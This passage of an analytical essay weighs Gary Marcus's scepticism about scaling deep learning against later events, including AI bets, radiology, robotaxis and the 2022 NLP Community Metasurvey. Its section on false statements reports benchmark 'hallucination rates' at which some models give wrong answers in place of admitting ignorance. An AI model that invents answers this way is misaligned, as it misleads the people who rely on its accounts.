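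The formal proof task has the strongest case for having been met already. In September 2025, Math Inc.'s Gauss system finished a formal proof of a strong version of the prime number theorem in three weeks, with help from mathematicians. A year later, Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean from the start. Marcus and Brundage had meanwhile made the task easier after discussions with Davis and the mathematician Daniel Litt. It now covers proofs that rest on results already in a formal library, and a system must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. Nobody seems to have run exactly that trial, but it would be surprising if a well-funded attempt failed.

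The video-game task looks further off, since models released up to June 2026 made almost no progress on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games under standard conditions. Cooking is even further off. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could clear dishes in homes it had never seen, with mixed success, and making dinner in those homes would be much harder.

Whether AI has made a Nobel-calibre discovery depends on how the judges read the wager's wording. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at least as great an achievement as most work that wins one. The wording also includes "paradigm-shifting" and "scientific". A proof that nobody yet understands hasn't changed how mathematicians think, and Alpöge's part in obtaining it may have exceeded the "little or no human involvement" that the wager allows.

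On September 2, before most of the autumn's mathematical results, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. Even then, that count was probably one too low because of the formal proofs. For the other tasks, it is defensible only if a task counts as unsolved until someone demonstrates it, but the judges may also count tasks that are merely feasible.

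For Brundage to win, AI can miss at most two tasks, so it must do at least one of the three prize-calibre ones even if it does all the others. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025. But forecasters on the same site thought it 96% likely that AI would do at least three of the five tasks in the Musk offer before 2030, so they expected that Marcus would have lost that bet if Musk had not ignored it.

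### Wagers on fixed tests

Bets with exact thresholds ended sooner, and sceptics lost them. In 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, bet at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of several milestones before 2026. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the milestones included scoring over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and over 90% on the MATH benchmark. Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both had expected slower progress, but neither was a critic of deep learning in Marcus's sense.

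Litt also lost a bet he made in 2025 against AI writing a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026.

Marcus's tasks are closer than benchmarks to what people mean by intelligence. Developers also train towards benchmarks, so a benchmark score can overstate how well a model does ordinary work. But with Marcus's tasks, both sides can look at the same system in 2027 and disagree about who won.

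### Radiologists

The essay opened with Hinton's 2016 advice that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus replied that no radiologist had lost their job to it.

Marcus was right about radiologists' employment, and has remained so. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's forecast as missed. AI Forecast Ledger also summarises an August 2026 article which found that AI had changed radiologists' work without replacing them. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

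But the jobs are weak evidence about what the software can do, because besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the number of readings by 44%. The trial fits Marcus's claim that people and machines complement each other, but not his broader claim that pattern recognition isn't good enough where errors can kill.

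### Driverless cars

Marcus gave the example of a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of a road. He thought deep learning would keep failing in unusual situations, and wrote to Musk that he could "absolutely guarantee" there would be no level 5 cars, which can drive themselves anywhere in any conditions, that year or the next. His prediction was correct, and there are still no level 5 cars.

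Driverless cars restricted to limited areas have done much better than the essay suggested they would. Fortune (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company gives more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers across 270 million driverless miles. Marcus thought deep learning was unsuitable for high-stakes conditions like these.

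Marcus can reply that Waymo didn't achieve driverless service by scaling alone. Its cars carry laser scanners and detailed maps, and the company approves each area before opening it. Unusual situations still cause failures. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars drove into a closed construction zone and one tried to get round the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Such situations have limited where the cars can go more than how safe they are. Marcus's later expectations are more modest. In Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, driverless taxis are common by 2029 but operate in fewer than half of the world's major cities.

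### False statements

Marcus's warning about made-up facts has held up better than the one about cars, though more for some models than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and lets them say that they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November. A few weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

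The rate is the share of questions a model doesn't know that it answers falsely, not the share of all questions. If two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, the one with a 59% rate will give about 24 false answers and the one with a 4% rate will give one or two. The questions are also harder than most that people ask, and the models had no search tool.

The figures support Marcus's main point, since Astra ranked second overall for ability and still guessed more often than not. A more capable model is not necessarily more honest, which is close to what he concluded from the LaMDA paper. But the gap between 59% and 4% is hard to explain if language models unavoidably invent answers. Invention looks more like something developers can train a model to do less, though the model then answers somewhat fewer questions.

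### Marcus on his own record

In early 2025 Marcus thought events had proved him right. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called scaling laws empirical observations and compared them to Moore's law, almost word for word as the essay had. Progress now came from letting models reason for longer, which Marcus took as a sign that new techniques were needed. He also cited continuing hallucinations and reasoning errors, and a price war among companies with nearly identical products. The only thing he said he hadn't anticipated was how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work.

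The claims about new techniques and prices are fair, but a third claim has held up poorly. Marcus wrote that there had been one huge advance since 2022 and that hundreds of billions of dollars had failed to produce another. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*, observes that reports of a wall had also filled the news in late 2024. The strongest results in mathematics and programming all came later. Marcus had allowed that longer reasoning would help in those two fields, but doubted that it would work as well in the messier world outside them.

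He made the same distinction about OpenAI's mathematical results in October 2026. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no value outside mathematics. He complained that nobody could tell which, because OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor its failure rate. The complaint is reasonable, and his position is noticeably more open than the essay's.

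By November Marcus was writing mainly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeated that language models were unreliable and profits elusive, and admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, and shares of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen 54%. Three days later, in *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped.

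Share prices are a poor test of an argument about comprehension, and Marcus himself attributed much of the fall to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over reports about personal conduct. Huang returned to the job within a week. The day after "Game over, man", Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

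## How many researchers doubted scaling

Most researchers who worked on language shared at least some of Marcus and Bender's doubts, according to the survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). Marcus and Bender could look like a few dissenters because they often argued against the heads of large companies. The survey ran in May and June 2022, soon after Marcus's essay, and its results were reported that August. Its lead author, Julian Michael, had written the long analysis of the octopus argument, and one of his ten co-authors, Samuel Bowman, had complained about underclaiming.

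### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies software for handling language. The survey was meant for people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 of them, or about 5%, completed the survey. The published figures cover only these 327 of the 480 people who completed it.

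Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option because they wanted people to pick a side, and the instructions asked anyone with even a slight preference to choose one of the weak answers. The agreement figures therefore include people who leaned only slightly towards agreeing. Respondents could also say that a question was ill-posed or that they didn't know enough to answer, and the percentages exclude those responses.

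Respondents then guessed what percentage of the target group would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers were wrong about each other's views. Such mistakes could lead someone to avoid a good topic because they expect reviewers to dislike it, or to waste pages defending a claim that most readers already accept.

These results bear most directly on scaling:

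| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Some important problems will need explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | 38% |
| Some important problems will need strong built-in assumptions designed by experts | 51% | 37% |
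| Recent large models are significant steps towards general intelligence | 57% | 57% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| The carbon footprint of training large models should be a major concern | 60% | 58% |

Many of the doubters still thought large models were important. 57% of respondents saw them as significant steps towards general intelligence and only 17% thought scaling would be enough, so roughly 40% or more must have thought the models were significant steps without thinking scaling would be enough. At least a third also rejected scaling as sufficient without thinking that explicit linguistic structure was necessary. A third of respondents said the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. Respondents had expected hardware and data scaling to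 be the most popular answer.

Survey respondents were about evenly split on whether a model could learn to understand language from text alone, the question behind the octopus argument. If the model also had images or other data about the world, 67% agreed that it could. The survey did not define "understand", so respondents used their own definitions.

Views on these questions were correlated, but not strongly. People who thought text-only models could understand language were less likely to say that the field focused too much on scale (a correlation of −0.35). Those who worried about carbon emissions were more likely to say so (0.38). When Michael and colleagues looked for clusters of opinion, the most prominent divide was between enthusiasm for scaling and opposition to it, but this explained only 11.7% of the variation in the data, and most respondents didn't fit neatly into either camp.

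### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling would be enough, but on average they expected 47% of the field to agree, the largest such gap in the survey. They also expected only a minority to support linguistic structure or expert-designed assumptions, but about half of respondents supported each. Gwern Branwen, who described scaling that year as a minority view among researchers, judged their opinions more accurately than they did.

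People with no idea what others think will probably choose a middle band, which pulls the average guess towards 50% whatever the true figure is. That could explain much of the largest gap, where the average guess was 47% and the true figure was 17%, and much of the gap where the guess was 58% and the true figure was 72%. It can't explain the guesses about linguistic structure, which averaged 38% when the true figure was 50%.

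The survey also asked whether at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific results in the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Although 61% of respondents thought this likely, their average guess was that only 42% would, so they mistook a majority view for a minority one. These smaller gaps are therefore better evidence that researchers misjudged their field. Michael and colleagues suspected that public discussion of new large models such as PaLM did not reflect what most of the field thought. The 5% of respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, at 21 points.

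### The sample and the wording

The 327 respondents were volunteers, so the 17% may be off by more than the roughly four percentage points expected from a random sample of that size. Of the respondents, 73% worked in academia. They were more likely than ACL members as a whole to live in the United States (58% versus 35%) and less likely to live in Asia or the Pacific (8% versus 26%). About three-quarters used Twitter to follow research, and 37% had heard about the survey there.

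In a later, peer-reviewed version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) noted that respondents may have expected more votes from industry, which people associate with scaling. If so, the mix of respondents explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Only 22% of respondents worked in industry, so even if every supporter of the scaling statement had worked there, about 77% of the industry group would have supported it. At that rate, about 60% of the whole field would have to work in industry for overall support to reach 47%.

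Americans were overrepresented in the sample, which may have made it less sceptical than the field, at least about language understanding. Among respondents in the United States, 61% thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Men were also more likely than women to think so (58% compared with 37%). Carbon emissions should be a major concern according to 78% of women and 51% of men.

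The wording of the scaling statement probably matters more than the sample. Respondents could assume all the data and computing power that could exist this century, but to agree they had to believe that existing techniques would solve "any" important problem. Someone who expected scaling to solve nine problems out of ten would have to disagree. The statement about understanding was much easier to accept, since respondents only had to believe that some model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The 17% are therefore the most committed believers in scaling, and many of the other 83% may have expected a great deal from it.

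The 72% who thought the field focused too much on scale are better evidence of widespread dissatisfaction, though that question is about priorities. A researcher can think scaling works and still want colleagues to work on something else, especially if only companies can afford the computing. People who thought private firms had too much influence were more likely to say the field focused too much on scale. The correlation of 0.43 was the strongest between any two questions from different parts of the survey.

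### Later polls

The best-known later figure comes from a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) for a report on the future of AI research. Of those surveyed, 67% were mainly academics and 53% were in North America. Among those who answered the question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Fortune (2025) contrasted the result with the optimism of Sam Altman and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that artificial general intelligence could come as early as 2026.

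News reports such as Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presented the 76% as a share of all 475 people. That is probably wrong, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on public perceptions of AI, and 31% those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If general intelligence attracted a similar share, the 76% is a share of the roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough to choose that topic.

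The AAAI survey also suggests that many researchers still expected symbolic methods to return. Of those who answered about reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. It's hard to know what they meant by half, since there is no agreed way to measure how symbolic a system is, such as a chatbot with a code interpreter. Panel members, including Kambhampati and Kautz, wrote the report's chapters, but the survey went to the association's wider community.

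Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers in fields including NLP, neuroscience and cognitive science between November 2024 and January 2025. About 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and about 40% thought that future systems using similar technology would be. Among students, 56% considered current systems intelligent, compared with about 23% of senior researchers.

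Side by side, the three polls seem to show doubt declining:

| Poll | Claim | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, mid-2022 | Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 83% |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | Scaling up current approaches will produce general intelligence | 76% |
| Højer and colleagues, winter 2024–25 | Future systems based on similar technology will be intelligent | 60% |

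The questions are too different to support that trend. A system could solve every practical problem in NLP, such as translation, without being generally intelligent, and some people would call a system intelligent long before it was general. Also, "existing techniques" in 2022 meant models like GPT-3 and PaLM, while "current approaches" in early 2025 could include reasoning models. Someone who thought that pretraining needed reinforcement learning on top might have rejected the claim in 2022 and accepted it in 2025 without changing their mind. The groups of people polled were different too. Still, most respondents were sceptical each time, even after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

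Højer and colleagues did see a change in views on understanding. Only about a third of their respondents said current systems lacked it, whereas the field had been evenly split in 2022. But respondents answered by ticking items on a list of things the systems lacked, and leaving an item unticked doesn't mean the person thinks the systems have it. On the same list, 47% didn't tick embodiment, though ChatGPT has no body. The 2022 question was also about models trained only on text, which most systems no longer were by the later poll.

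All three polls came before the mathematical results of 2026, so they can't show whether those results changed many minds. Whether scaling existing designs would be enough was still an open question that April, when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, called it "arguably the central disagreement".

Repeating the 2022 survey would give a better comparison, but it would still reach a different group. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences*, describes language research moving away from the conferences that Michael and colleagues used to define their population. Language models also disrupted the field, and at least one of the 19 current and former NLP researchers whom Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed described an "existential crisis". Researchers who left the field or changed subject may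 well have had different views from those who stayed.

### The survey's forecasts

The prediction about the most-cited systems of 2030 now looks poor, though it could still come true. It surprised Michael and colleagues even in 2022, because the most-cited systems at the time took little from cognitive science beyond loose ideas of neurons, attention and tokens, all more than 50 years old. Reasoning models might count, on a generous reading, because they resemble Kahneman's System 2, but developers didn't build them by applying a specific finding from psychology.

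More than four in five respondents expected industry to produce the most widely cited papers of the next ten years. This looks like a good forecast so far, since many of the leading models came from companies. Thirty percent expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, with funding and jobs falling by at least half from their peak, and 62% expected one within thirty years. Spending on language models has grown enormously since then, but the ten-year forecast runs until 2032. Some respondents thought that NLP might stop being a separate field, which would make a fall in its funding hard to measure.

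The claim about scaling is still hard to judge. Reinforcement learning was an established technique in 2022, so a supporter could count reasoning models as scaled-up versions of existing methods, but a critic could reply that almost nobody was then training language models to reason that way. By 2023, Michael and colleagues had already pointed out that the best models combined more training data with new techniques.

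They also discussed a method for finding the right answer when most people are wrong, which is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, for example, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know it isn't expect others to get it wrong, so "no" gets more votes than people predict. The method has a more mixed record with forecasts, and Michael and colleagues warned against treating its answers as true. In their survey it would have favoured the prediction about industry, which looks right, but also the one about linguistics and cognitive science, which is probably wrong.
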